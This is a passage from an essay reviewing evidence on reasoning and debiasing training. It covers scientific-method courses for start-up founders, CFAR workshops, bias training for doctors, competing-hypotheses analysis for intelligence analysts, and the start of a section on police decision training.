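The clearest result is that trained firms were more likely to close. About 34% of all firms closed during the study, and the estimated effect implies closure rates of roughly 39% for trained firms and 29% for the others. At any given time, trained firms that were still open were about 44% more likely to close than other firms still open. Camuffo and colleagues also report that trained firms closed 2.7 weeks earlier on average, but this calculation includes the two-thirds of firms that did not close, so it partly reflects the higher closure rate among trained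 firms.

The evidence on changing course is less consistent. The first trial found that trained founders made more radical changes, but none of the later three trials found this. An earlier working paper on the same 759 firms, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that training led to fewer changes. The published version concludes that trained founders prefer a few changes to none or many. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once, and 3.7 points less likely to change course more than twice. But the training had no clear effect on the share who never changed course or who changed course twice. Because researchers have described the pattern in three different ways, it needs to be tested in a new trial that specifies the expected result in advance.

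For revenue, all four estimates are positive, which is encouraging. Most of the firms earned very little, however, and a few earned a great deal. The average was about €15,750, and the highest was €1,489,026. That single firm moved the average of whichever group it belonged to by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect. The standard deviation was about €83,000, so the standard error of a simple difference between two groups of 380 is

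83,000 × √(2 ÷ 380) ≈ €6,000

By this simple calculation, chance would produce a gap of €7,000 or more in either direction about a quarter of the time. Camuffo and colleagues obtain a p-value of 0.03 by grouping firms by trial, instructor and type of training when they estimate the uncertainty, but this method can understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. The training may well raise revenue, but the trials leave doubt about whether it does and by how much.

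These trials measured outcomes at higher levels than the evaluations of any course described so far. Closing a firm or changing its product is a decision with real stakes (level 3), and revenue is a consequence of such decisions (level 4). The founders reported these outcomes themselves by telephone, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether they closed a business than about whether they excel at finding opportunities.

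### Better choices, earlier exits or extra attention?

The comparison group had the same instructors, number of sessions and telephone calls, so most of the difference can't come from having a mentor and a reason to work on a plan, which is how training programmes often help. The instructors knew which class they were teaching, but the researchers supervised the sessions to keep standards equal. Any definite procedure might have worked as well as the scientific one, because the comparison founders were taught no particular method and were free to choose how to use the tools. A third group that learned a different procedure would show whether theories and hypotheses matter.

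The best-supported effect of the training is that more founders quit, but this is a benefit only if the right firms closed. Camuffo and colleagues treat closing as a benefit because it frees time and money for better projects. A founder who keeps going only because of past spending would gain by stopping. But nobody can observe what the closed firms would have earned. The training might have helped founders recognise hopeless ideas, or it might have made them more pessimistic about every idea, much as calibration training seems to have shifted the Canadian intelligence analysts' confidence across all their judgments.

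Camuffo and colleagues offer a model that includes both possibilities. At each stage, a founder estimates the chance that the current idea will succeed. If it is above the founder's threshold, the founder commits to the idea. If it is below, the founder changes to another idea if that one looks likely enough to succeed, and otherwise closes. Training affects this process in two ways:

- "Efficient search" means that a theory helps founders rank their ideas and start with the best. On its own, it would lead more founders to commit and fewer to close.
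- "Methodic doubt" means that founders become more aware of how an idea could fail, and so demand a higher chance of success. On its own, it would lead more founders to close.

Since trained founders closed more often, the researchers infer that doubt had the larger effect on closing. But a higher threshold isn't always an improvement. In the earlier example, where the company should launch if the chance of success is above one in three, a founder taught to insist on even odds would abandon a launch with a 40% chance and give up an expected gain of 10. Innovation Growth Lab's *Confused or unimaginative*, written by the team behind the first trial, says that the approach reduces both false positives (pursuing bad ideas) and false negatives (rejecting good ones). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so reducing both requires better information or better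 judgment.

The revenue figures are relevant here because quitting cannot raise a firm's revenue. A closed firm stops earning, and the data don't include money its founder saves or earns elsewhere. If trained firms earned more on average although more of them had closed, their survivors must have earned considerably more than the comparison group's. On the simplifying assumption that closed firms earned nothing, survivors would have averaged about €32,000 in the trained group and €17,000 in the comparison group. Caution alone would be hard-pressed to explain that gap, which would suggest that trained founders had chosen better ideas or developed them better. But this calculation depends entirely on the uncertain revenue estimate.

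The model is also too flexible to be tested by the results that inspired it. Its two mechanisms have opposite effects, so some mixture of them can fit almost any pattern of closing and changing course. The working paper used the same two mechanisms to explain why trained founders made fewer changes. A better test would have experienced investors rate every idea before the training starts. Trained founders should then mostly close the low-rated firms if the method improves judgment, but close high- and low-rated firms alike if it only makes them cautious.

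The training may not have changed founders' reasoning much. The research assistants scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, from 0 to 5, based on answers to open questions. Training raised the score by 0.32, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of that rise may be vocabulary, since people who have attended a course on hypotheses are likely to talk about them. Camuffo and colleagues estimate that each additional point brings about €20,000 in revenue and makes closing the startup 28 percentage points more likely. They essentially divide the effect of the training by the rise in the score, which assumes that training works only by making founders more scientific. The estimates therefore can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

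No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public register of repeated studies, lists the 2024 paper as the only replication of the 2020 trial and lists no replication of the 2024 paper. Three of the four researchers from the 2020 trial also worked on the 2024 paper, and its 759 firms include the 116 from the 2020 trial.

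## Workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality

The founders in Italy and London each applied their training to one business. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit from the San Francisco Bay Area, has tried since 2012 to teach methods that people can use on almost anything, from choosing a career to taking the stairs. It grew out of the rationalist community, a loose group of people who discuss, online and in person, how to think more clearly. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that about 1,900 people have attended its programmes of four and a half days or longer. Until 2020, most of its donations came from people worried about AI, many of whom valued CFAR for recruiting researchers to work on the problem.

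A workshop brings together about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, by a participant who flew from Australia to Texas, describes about six hours of classes a day. In the classes the participant thought best, an instructor spent 20 minutes giving six to ten students practical examples of a technique, which they then practised in pairs for 40 minutes. Participants also spent hours talking in groups of three, and some cried. In an activity called Questing, one person worked on a problem of their own for 10 or 15 minutes while a partner watched or helped.

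*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) lists 13 core classes, which are mostly about plans, habits, motives and disagreements and include little statistics. The Center wants people to learn when intuition and calculation are each reliable, not to suppress their intuitions in favour of calculation. Its staff also doubt that explanation is enough. The handbook's introduction compares reading it without attending a workshop to reading about how to swing a tennis racket.

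### Two techniques for acting on what one knows

Trigger-action planning attaches a small action to a specific event. Sabien gives the example of someone who wants more exercise but always takes the elevator. Planning to take the stairs "when I go inside" is likely to fail, because going inside is a vague cue and climbing stairs takes willpower. A better plan is to look at the stairs when they feel the metal door handle. The person then remembers the goal when it matters, and can still decide either way. The Center used to recommend planning to take the stairs, until it learned that some former participants touched the door handle, took the elevator and felt guilty.

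People are supposed to rehearse each plan in their heads ten times. The same method could help someone apply a rule of reasoning. A diner who tends to finish bad meals could plan to ask "would I eat this if it were free?" whenever they think "but I've paid for it." Most courses in cost-benefit rules leave students to notice for themselves when a rule applies.

This technique has much better support than the rest of the programme. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and had studied them for almost 30 years when Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer wrote *If-then planning*. Sabien cites a review of 94 studies with 8,461 participants, in which the plans had an average effect of d = 0.65. That is more than twice the effect of the average debiasing lesson, but the two figures measure different things. The plans help people carry out decisions they have already made, including poor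 ones such as buying a lottery ticket every Friday.

Making one plan is also easier than continuing to make them at home. One reader of the handbook planned to shut a particular door fully every time and practised doing it, but the plan still failed when the reader was carrying something heavy, talking to someone or pushing a scooter. This is another small example of the problem of transfer.

The other technique, Murphyjitsu, is for finding weak points in a plan. Suppose someone intends to go running twice a week. *Murphyjitsu*, a chapter from the handbook, tells them to imagine that months have passed and the plan has failed, and to ask how surprised they are. If they aren't shocked, they explain what went wrong. Perhaps they got home tired and it was already dark. They change the plan to prevent that, for example by running at lunchtime, and repeat the exercise until failure would really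 surprise them.

Simply asking people to be pessimistic doesn't work very well. In an experiment the chapter describes, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Other research has found that people think of more ways an outcome could come about if they imagine it has already happened. But nobody had formally tested the whole procedure when the chapter was written.

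Murphyjitsu relies on a person's experience with similar situations. The chapter gives the example of drivers who brake hard the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. The technique should therefore help more with a fourth attempt to take up running than with a first attempt to found a company.

### Fifteen people admitted by chance

In the summer of 2012 the Center randomly admitted 15 applicants to some of its first workshops and used 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. The Center said the study had low statistical power but still provided some evidence that the workshops had no effect on these outcomes.

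How much evidence depends on the size of effect that one had hoped for. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(1/15 + 1/17) ≈ 0.35

A measured difference of zero would therefore be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.7 in either direction. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.0, which would put the average participant ahead of 84% of the control group, but only about a one in eight chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Adjusting for people's answers before the workshop would improve these odds, but modest effects would still be hard to detect.

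A non-significant result would occur 95% of the time if the workshop had no effect and 20% of the time if its effect were 1.0. By Bayes's rule, the trial's non-significant result therefore raises the odds of no effect, relative to an effect of 1.0, almost fivefold, which is a good reason to doubt that four days can greatly change a person's income. But a non-significant result would still occur about 92% of the time if the true effect were 0.2, so the trial gives almost no reason to favor no effect over a small one.

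Two of the many measures did improve significantly. Participants rated themselves as more emotionally stable (p = 0.002) and higher in self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve the problems one faces (p = 0.007). Luck alone is not a very good explanation, because even with 50 independent measures, two results this strong would appear by chance only about 5% of the time. But the participants were rating themselves, and they knew they had attended a workshop meant to make them better at solving their problems. The effects were probably also exaggerated. With 32 people, a p-value of 0.002 requires a difference of roughly one standard deviation, whereas the Center's later and larger study found a gain in emotional stability of 0.13 standard deviations.

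The Center said that details, including the negative results, would soon appear on its blog. When it published the later study, a member of the 2012 control group complained that it had never reported the data from the first trial, and said this made the new results less trustworthy to them. The Center replied that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, that not publishing had been a mistake, and that it would write up the numbers. The complaint was fair, because other researchers can pool small trials, and readers can't judge two good results properly without knowing how many measures showed nothing.

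### A survey of 135 participants

For the study Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, the Center dropped the control group and surveyed more people. It sent everyone who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 one survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first, 135 (69%) took the second. The surveys were 361 days apart on average, with a range of 190 to 564.

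Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant improvement. The table shows the largest and smallest changes and some in between.

| Measure | Change (d) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
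| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The largest gain is one of the least trustworthy. It was on four questions about how people carry out projects. The biggest change among them was in whether people think about obstacles in advance, which the workshop taught them to do, and Keys acknowledges that participants may have learned which answer sounds good. Self-flattery is less likely to distort answers about income. The survey measured the change in income fairly precisely, ruling out a gain of more than about 0.16 standard deviations, but a year is a short time for better decisions to raise pay.

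Very little of the survey tested reasoning directly. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. To avoid practice effects, the Center gave the puzzle to one half of the group before the workshop and the other half afterwards, which left too few people to tell whether the gain was real. Its tests of calibration, anchoring and the effects of wording also had too few people to detect a bias even before the workshop, so they couldn't show whether the workshop had reduced one.

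Keys explains that a control group would have required the Center to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. Without one, it could study a much larger sample. Keys also argues that a control group that stayed at home would not show whether the workshop had changed people's idea of a good answer. That is true, but such a group would have shown how much people improve without a workshop.

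Two common worries about such surveys, that some people don't answer and that people may be steadily improving for other reasons, matter less here. If everyone who failed to answer had stayed the same, the true effects would be 69% of those reported. For the last two workshops, the Center followed up with people until 88% had replied, and the average improvement was no smaller. If people were steadily improving for other reasons, those who answered after a longer gap would have reported more improvement, but they did not.

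Regression to the mean is harder to exclude, since someone who books a workshop when life feels stuck might have recovered within six months anyway. Keys asked five staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives, and their guesses averaged close to neutral. Many participants had signed up months ahead, which gave some of them time to recover before the first survey. With little extra effort, the Center could also have surveyed participants at sign-up to measure how much they changed while waiting.

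The figures for romance illustrate the difficulty. Satisfaction with romantic life rose by 0.15, apparently because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58% to 67%. The workshop may have helped some of them find a partner, but their average age was about 27, and some single people that age find a partner in any given year.

The participant who went to Texas compared the 0.36 gain in work satisfaction with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. A commenter objected, and the participant agreed, that the antidepressant figure is the improvement over a placebo, while the workshop figure is the whole change from one survey to the next.

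The 2015 study's questions covered real behaviour and its consequences (levels 3 and 4), but its results can't establish that the workshop caused the changes. The 2012 trial could have shown that the workshop caused a change only if the effect was very large, and it found no effect of that size on the outcomes people would most want to improve.

### Another seminar, other content

*Experiential Learning Groups* (Safigan, 2009) followed 30 adults who attended a three-day intensive group course in personal growth run by the company Foundations Seminars. They also reported greater well-being afterwards. The gains were between 0.5 and 1.2 and lasted through 14 weeks of follow-up.

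These are several times the Center's gains in happiness and life satisfaction. The other seminar had different participants and a much shorter follow-up, so the larger gains don't show that it was better. Its study was also a before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses. But if people report feeling better after a seminar with quite different content, feeling better after a CFAR workshop is poor evidence that the rationality techniques were responsible. Both programmes take people away from their routines for several days of intense activity with strangers, which might be enough to make them feel better.

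The Center might not regard this as a criticism. Keys counts a new friend or a changed self-image among the ways a workshop can work, and Salamon writes that the staff designed workshops to help people make friends. The participant in Texas saved at least 20 hours of research work by talking it through with instructors, and thought that other advisers could probably have helped as much. Someone deciding whether to attend need not care which part of the workshop helps, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether teaching people to reason better improves their lives. To find out, the Center would have to compare its workshop with an equally long and friendly retreat that taught something else, much as Camuffo and colleagues gave the founders in their comparison group a full course of their own.

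### Workshops since 2025

CFAR held its first regular workshop since 2022 in November 2025, and another followed in Texas in January 2026. About two-thirds of the content is old. Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on income, and can ask for a refund if the workshop doesn't seem worth it two weeks after they get home. Salamon says that randomised trials haven't verified most of the material. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) lists the question of what data to collect as one of the Center's unsolved puzzles.

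There seems to be no newer evaluation with a comparison group. The Center kept collecting surveys like those of 2015, and in 2017 it published a report that covered what former participants had contributed to the world but left out most measures of how they had changed. For the new workshops, Salamon mentions exit surveys, in which Questing was the most popular activity. The staff can learn from such surveys which classes people enjoyed, but not what they did differently a year later.

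The workshops could also harm a few people even if they help participants on average. The announcement advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to ask a psychiatrist first. Sabien, who used to direct the curriculum, replied to the announcement by advising friends and family not to attend, and doubted that some of the staff would reliably put participants' interests first. Sabien added that this hadn't seemed to be a problem for at least 95% of past participants. A survey like the one in 2015 could easily miss serious harm to one person in twenty, especially since, as Keys points out, people who got worse may be the least likely to answer.

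Now that workshops are running again, the Center could run a better trial without making anyone wait a year. It could ask applicants who are free for either of two workshops about eleven weeks apart, as the two pilots were, to accept random assignment to one. It could then survey both groups just before the second workshop. With 25 people per workshop, seven pairs of workshops would provide 175 people in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

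## Doctors and intelligence analysts taught to check their reasoning

Participants in CFAR's workshops choose their own problems, so researchers can rarely say what the right decision would have been. A diagnosis is easier to judge, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) puts the share of wrong diagnoses across medicine at 10 to 15%. Many medical schools now teach students about biases, hoping to reduce these errors. Intelligence agencies have also made serious errors, and they train analysts in structured procedures for weighing evidence.

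### How a diagnosis goes wrong

Doctors usually think of a possible diagnosis early, then ask questions and order tests to confirm it or rule it out. Settling on a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives is called premature closure. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, give the example of a patient who is short of breath after an operation. Surgery raises the risk of blood clots, so the doctor diagnoses a clot in the lungs and looks no further. The patient actually has fluid in the lungs, which a more careful examination would have shown.

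In a related error called search satisficing, a doctor finds one real problem, stops looking, and misses a second. For example, a doctor who spots a broken bone on an x-ray of an injured hand may miss a dislocated fingertip on the same x-ray.

A recent or memorable case can also mislead doctors through availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment in Mamede (2010), residents (doctors in specialist training) worked on some cases and later diagnosed others that looked similar. When second-year residents answered quickly, they tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis, and a second, more reflective look improved their accuracy. Just reading about a disease may be enough to cause the bias. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on a disease six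 hours before the next part of the experiment. *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, a post on the doctor's blog First10EM, describes a 2021 study by Ly as a demonstration of the bias in real emergency departments.

These shortcuts are usually right, because most patients who seem to have a common disease do have it. Training therefore has to teach doctors when to distrust a first impression, which is harder than teaching them that first impressions can be wrong.

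### A seminar on spotting one's own biases

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested such training on 191 final-year medical students who were each spending four weeks in emergency medicine at McMaster University in Canada. The first eight groups (145 students) attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias. They learned to monitor their own thinking, identify a possible bias and take a deliberate step to counter it. They then practised on cases with an x-ray or an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and got feedback. The next three groups (46 students) had those 90 minutes for private study.

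More than three weeks later, the researchers hid six relevant cases in a 48-question exam. Two cases had two correct diagnoses, like the case of the injured hand. Two had only one, to catch students who had simply learned to add a second. In the last two, a common disease seemed to fit but an uncommon one was correct, such as a lung abscess that could be mistaken for pneumonia.

| Result | Trained students | Untrained students |
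|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences is statistically reliable. Both groups added a second diagnosis more readily when doing so was wrong than when it was right, so the seminar had not taught students to tell the two situations apart. The exam included the same biases and the same kinds of test as the seminar, so the seminar failed even at level 1.

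The study could have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so it would have missed a true gain of 10 points about seven times in ten. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) describes the students as randomised, but the researchers assigned them by rotation, and the two groups came largely from different school years. The untrained students may have been weaker, since only 55% of them got the diagnosis right on the cases with a single problem, compared with 77% of the trained students. If so, the comparison favoured the seminar, which makes its failure to show a benefit more convincing.

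Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may not have the problem the seminar was meant to solve. Students who have seen few patients have few memorable cases to mislead them and already work through a diagnosis slowly. Experienced doctors might benefit more, but this study can't show whether they would.

### Learning to tell similar diseases apart

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught doctors about diseases rather than biases. They randomly assigned 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian hospitals to practise on either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea.

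The practice took two hours. For each written case, the residents gave a diagnosis and then filled in a table comparing it with the alternatives. They listed the findings for and against each disease, and the findings that should have been present but weren't. They picked out the features that distinguish one disease from another. Finally, they compared their tables with those of four experts and marked what they had overlooked.

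A week later, the residents took part in what the researchers presented as two unrelated studies. In the first, they read several cases, each with a diagnosis, and judged how likely the diagnosis was to be correct. One of the cases was either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. In the second, they diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but all six were something else. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5.

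Since everyone had practised on one group of diseases and not the other, the average scores can be arranged like this:

| Practice a week earlier | Cases resembling the disease just seen | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| On the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Residents did badly on cases that resembled the one they had just seen when they had no relevant practice. With practice, they scored 0.16 higher (p = 0.004) and gave the misleading diagnosis in about 10% of these cases instead of 20%.

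Mamede and colleagues compare the exercise to immunisation against bias, but it may simply have made residents better at diagnosing those diseases. Practice was associated with a gain of 0.16 when a misleading case came first and 0.05 when it did not, and the researchers' analysis implies that the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). Which explanation is right matters for the theory of bias but makes little difference to patients.

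The evidence reaches only level 1, since the residents diagnosed written cases of the kind they had practised. The researchers expect that doctors would need to repeat the exercise for the benefit to last. Doctors would also need a separate exercise for each group of similar diseases. Croskerry and colleagues count about 25 possible causes of chest discomfort and about 300 of headache. Even after practice, the residents earned well under half the available marks on these deliberately difficult cases.

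### What the reviews count as success

Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, found 17 studies with 1,530 participants, only 30 of whom were fully trained physicians. Diagnoses became more accurate in eight studies and did not improve in five. The other four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. No study examined decisions about real patients or reported a long-term follow-up.

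The review counts eight successes in thirteen attempts and credits lessons about biases with improving accuracy in six of the eight studies that used them, but its figures don't quite add up. It counts 14 successes across three kinds of training, whereas the eight successful studies could supply no more than 12, because at most four of them combined two kinds. It also treats the Brazilian experiment as education about bias, although the residents learned nothing about biases. The count is therefore weak evidence for the kind of seminar that failed at McMaster.

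Some programmes give doctors a tool to use while they diagnose, so they don't have to remember a lesson. O'Sullivan and Schofield tested one in a randomised trial with online cases (*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*). Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2019), apparently describing the same trial, reports that the tool had no measurable effect on bias, although in interviews it seemed to improve doctors' thinking.

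More recent guides for teachers disagree about whether to teach debiasing. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, presents a lecture for new emergency residents and describes the research as mixed but generally favourable. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* also recommends lessons on bias, citing a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues in which trained students did better on five cases built around common biases. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* recommends such lessons too, although it says current methods have little or no effect on accuracy. Pelaccia and colleagues advise against teaching debiasing at all.

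Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ginsburg's favourable summary covers "a variety of outcome measures", while Pelaccia and colleagues consider only whether doctors make fewer diagnostic errors. Training that helps residents define premature closure counts as a success by Ginsburg's standard, even if the residents make no fewer diagnostic errors. The 2025 average of 54 trials can't resolve the disagreement, because it covers lessons for students in general.

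### Missing knowledge or hasty thinking?

A dispute about why doctors make mistakes underlies this advice. It was under way by 2017, when Norman, Sherbino and colleagues published *In Reply to Croskerry and to Patel and Bergl*. Croskerry's side holds that many errors begin with fast, intuitive judgments that doctors fail to check. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors occur in both fast and slow thinking because the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge.

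Doctors seem to gain little accuracy from slowing down, which suggests that haste doesn't cause most of their errors. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors saw electrocardiograms and chest x-rays for between 0.175 and 1 second and judged whether they were normal. They were right about 70 to 83% of the time, and longer viewing helped only a little. In a second experiment, which allowed up to 20 seconds per image, doctors who took longer detected more real diseases but also reported more that weren't there, and overall accuracy barely changed after the first five seconds.

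Norman's side also doubts that anyone can identify biases reliably enough to correct them. In a study by Zwaan and colleagues, members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written cases. They agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. They also found twice as many biases when a case's last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong, which looks like hindsight bias.

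Royce and colleagues reply that the experiments on speed are poor tests. In one, residents told to be thorough spent only about 20 seconds longer per case than residents told to be quick, and nobody taught them what to reflect on. One case was a textbook example of carbon monoxide poisoning, which senior residents would probably recognise halfway through the case. Slow answers may also be less accurate because people take longer when they don't know the answer.

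Their main evidence comes from more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts. Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of the cases, and 73% of those errors, or about 15% of all cases, involved a lapse in reasoning. Reviewers attributed only 3% of all cases to missing knowledge, about a fifth as many. The difference is large, but every case had already led to a complaint, and the Zwaan study suggests that reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong will find faults in the reasoning behind it.

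The two sides also classify some mistakes differently, so counting those mistakes will not show who is right. Suppose a doctor knows about a disease but doesn't think of it when a patient has it. Royce and colleagues would call this a failure of reasoning, because the doctor could have defined the disease if asked. Norman and colleagues would say that the doctor couldn't retrieve the knowledge when it was needed.

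Comparing doctors by experience is a better test, since experienced doctors should make fewer errors if knowledge is what matters. Pelaccia and colleagues note that experts differ from novices mainly in how many cases they have seen. But Royce and colleagues cite an experiment by Krupat and colleagues in which contradictory information appeared halfway through four cases. Senior physicians were no more accurate than residents or medical students, and they were more likely to stick with their first impression. Knowing typical cases evidently doesn't guarantee that a doctor will notice when a case is unusual.

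Croskerry and colleagues can also object that nobody has tested their method fairly. They expect training to work only if it is forceful, sustained, tailored to different biases and maintained for life, and a 90-minute seminar meets none of these conditions. Royce and colleagues describe a longer course that left residents more aware of biases even a year later, but they concede that such teaching has not conclusively improved results for patients. Croskerry and colleagues also require people to be skilled at detecting biases in themselves and others, which the Zwaan study suggests even specialists would struggle to do.

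So far, there is better evidence for spending a two-hour lesson on comparing similar diseases than on lecturing about bias. But the Brazilian study also had more experienced participants than the McMaster study, and it tested them after one week instead of three. A direct comparison would randomly assign residents to one of the two kinds of lesson and test them on diseases that neither lesson had covered. A general skill at checking one's reasoning should still help with those diseases, whereas knowledge of jaundice should not.

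### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts seldom have a stock of similar cases with known answers, so they can't easily use the Brazilian method, but their best-known technique resembles the residents' tables. Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, developed this technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and every important piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst tries to reject hypotheses, and favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

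Suppose a country has moved tanks to its border. It may be holding an exercise, bluffing to win concessions, or preparing to attack. The numbers in brackets are the chances of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true. The standard method doesn't require them.

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks are at the border | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.9) |
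| Field hospitals have stocked up on blood | Inconsistent (0.1) | Inconsistent (0.2) | Consistent (0.8) |
| The army has not called up reservists | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.8) | Inconsistent (0.3) |
| State television threatens the neighbour nightly | Inconsistent (0.3) | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.8) |
| Inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The table clearly helps by showing that the tanks fit all three hypotheses. They may be the most alarming item, but they are no evidence of an attack in particular.

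Counting inconsistencies can still mislead analysts. By that count, the exercise is the weakest hypothesis, and a bluff and an attack are tied. But suppose that 80% of such troop movements in the past were exercises, 15% were bluffs and 5% came before attacks. If the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, Bayes's rule gives a 41% chance of an exercise, 41% of a bluff and 18% of an attack. The count leaves out how common each explanation is, and it gives slightly surprising evidence the same weight as nearly impossible evidence. Heuer warned analysts not to take their conclusion directly from the matrix, but they then have to judge the probabilities unaided.

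In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a task for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts wrote down their reasoning as they worked. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

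In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort who used whatever method they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, which the technique is meant to help with. But their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained analysts', and less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more often. The two papers share two researchers, a similar design and the same number of analysts, so they shouldn't count as independent tests.

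This evidence reaches level 1, where the technique failed. The training seems to have helped analysts sort the evidence but not combine it. Other training for such professionals has also had mixed results. Risk analysts showed less bias on puzzles after training, but a calibration course did not improve the self-knowledge of analysts who took it. An agency might still want the matrix as a record that colleagues can check, though neither experiment was designed to measure that benefit.

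### Correcting the answers instead of the analysts

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami also tried to improve the same analysts' judgments after they had made them. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent. For example, an analyst might assign 40%, 35%, 25% and 20% to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These probabilities add up to 120%, but they should add up to 100%. The correction with the smallest sum of squared changes subtracts 5 points from each, leaving 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. They then combined the corrected judgments of different analysts.

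Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%, which would cut an error of 20 percentage points to about 8. A computer carried out both steps, so the analysts didn't have to learn a rule, notice that it applied or remember to use it.

Averaging helps when people err in different directions. If the correct probability is 40% and three analysts say 30%, 50% and 70%, their errors average about 17 points, but their mean of 50% is only 10 points off. If they say 60%, 70% and 80%, the mean is 30 points off, the same as their average error. Averaging therefore wouldn't correct a belief that the whole agency shares, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The method also requires several analysts to give numerical probabilities for the same hypotheses, and it can't add a hypothesis that none of them has considered.

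## Police officers, young men and judges trained in how to decide

The experiments with doctors and intelligence analysts mostly scored answers to written problems. Police departments, schools and courts record decisions people make in everyday work and life, so researchers can look for an effect of training without giving anyone a test. Like the trials with start-up founders, studies that use these records can show what people did (level 3) and sometimes what came of it (level 4).

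### Looking for another explanation

A police officer who meets a large man shouting in a dark alley and sees something glint in his hand may decide at once that it is a gun, and shoot a man holding a phone. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, argue that the mental demands of police work cause some of these mistakes, as do bad officers and weak rules. The course they designed for the Chicago police, Situational Decision-making, has officers practise thinking of other explanations before they act.

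The course teaches five steps. Officers learn to notice when they are getting angry or afraid, for example when someone refuses to show ID. They learn to calm themselves with breathing exercises, which they practise while listening to recordings of difficult radio calls. They then think of more than one explanation for what they see and more than one way to respond, and consider the consequences of each response. The last three steps resemble decision analysis without the numbers.

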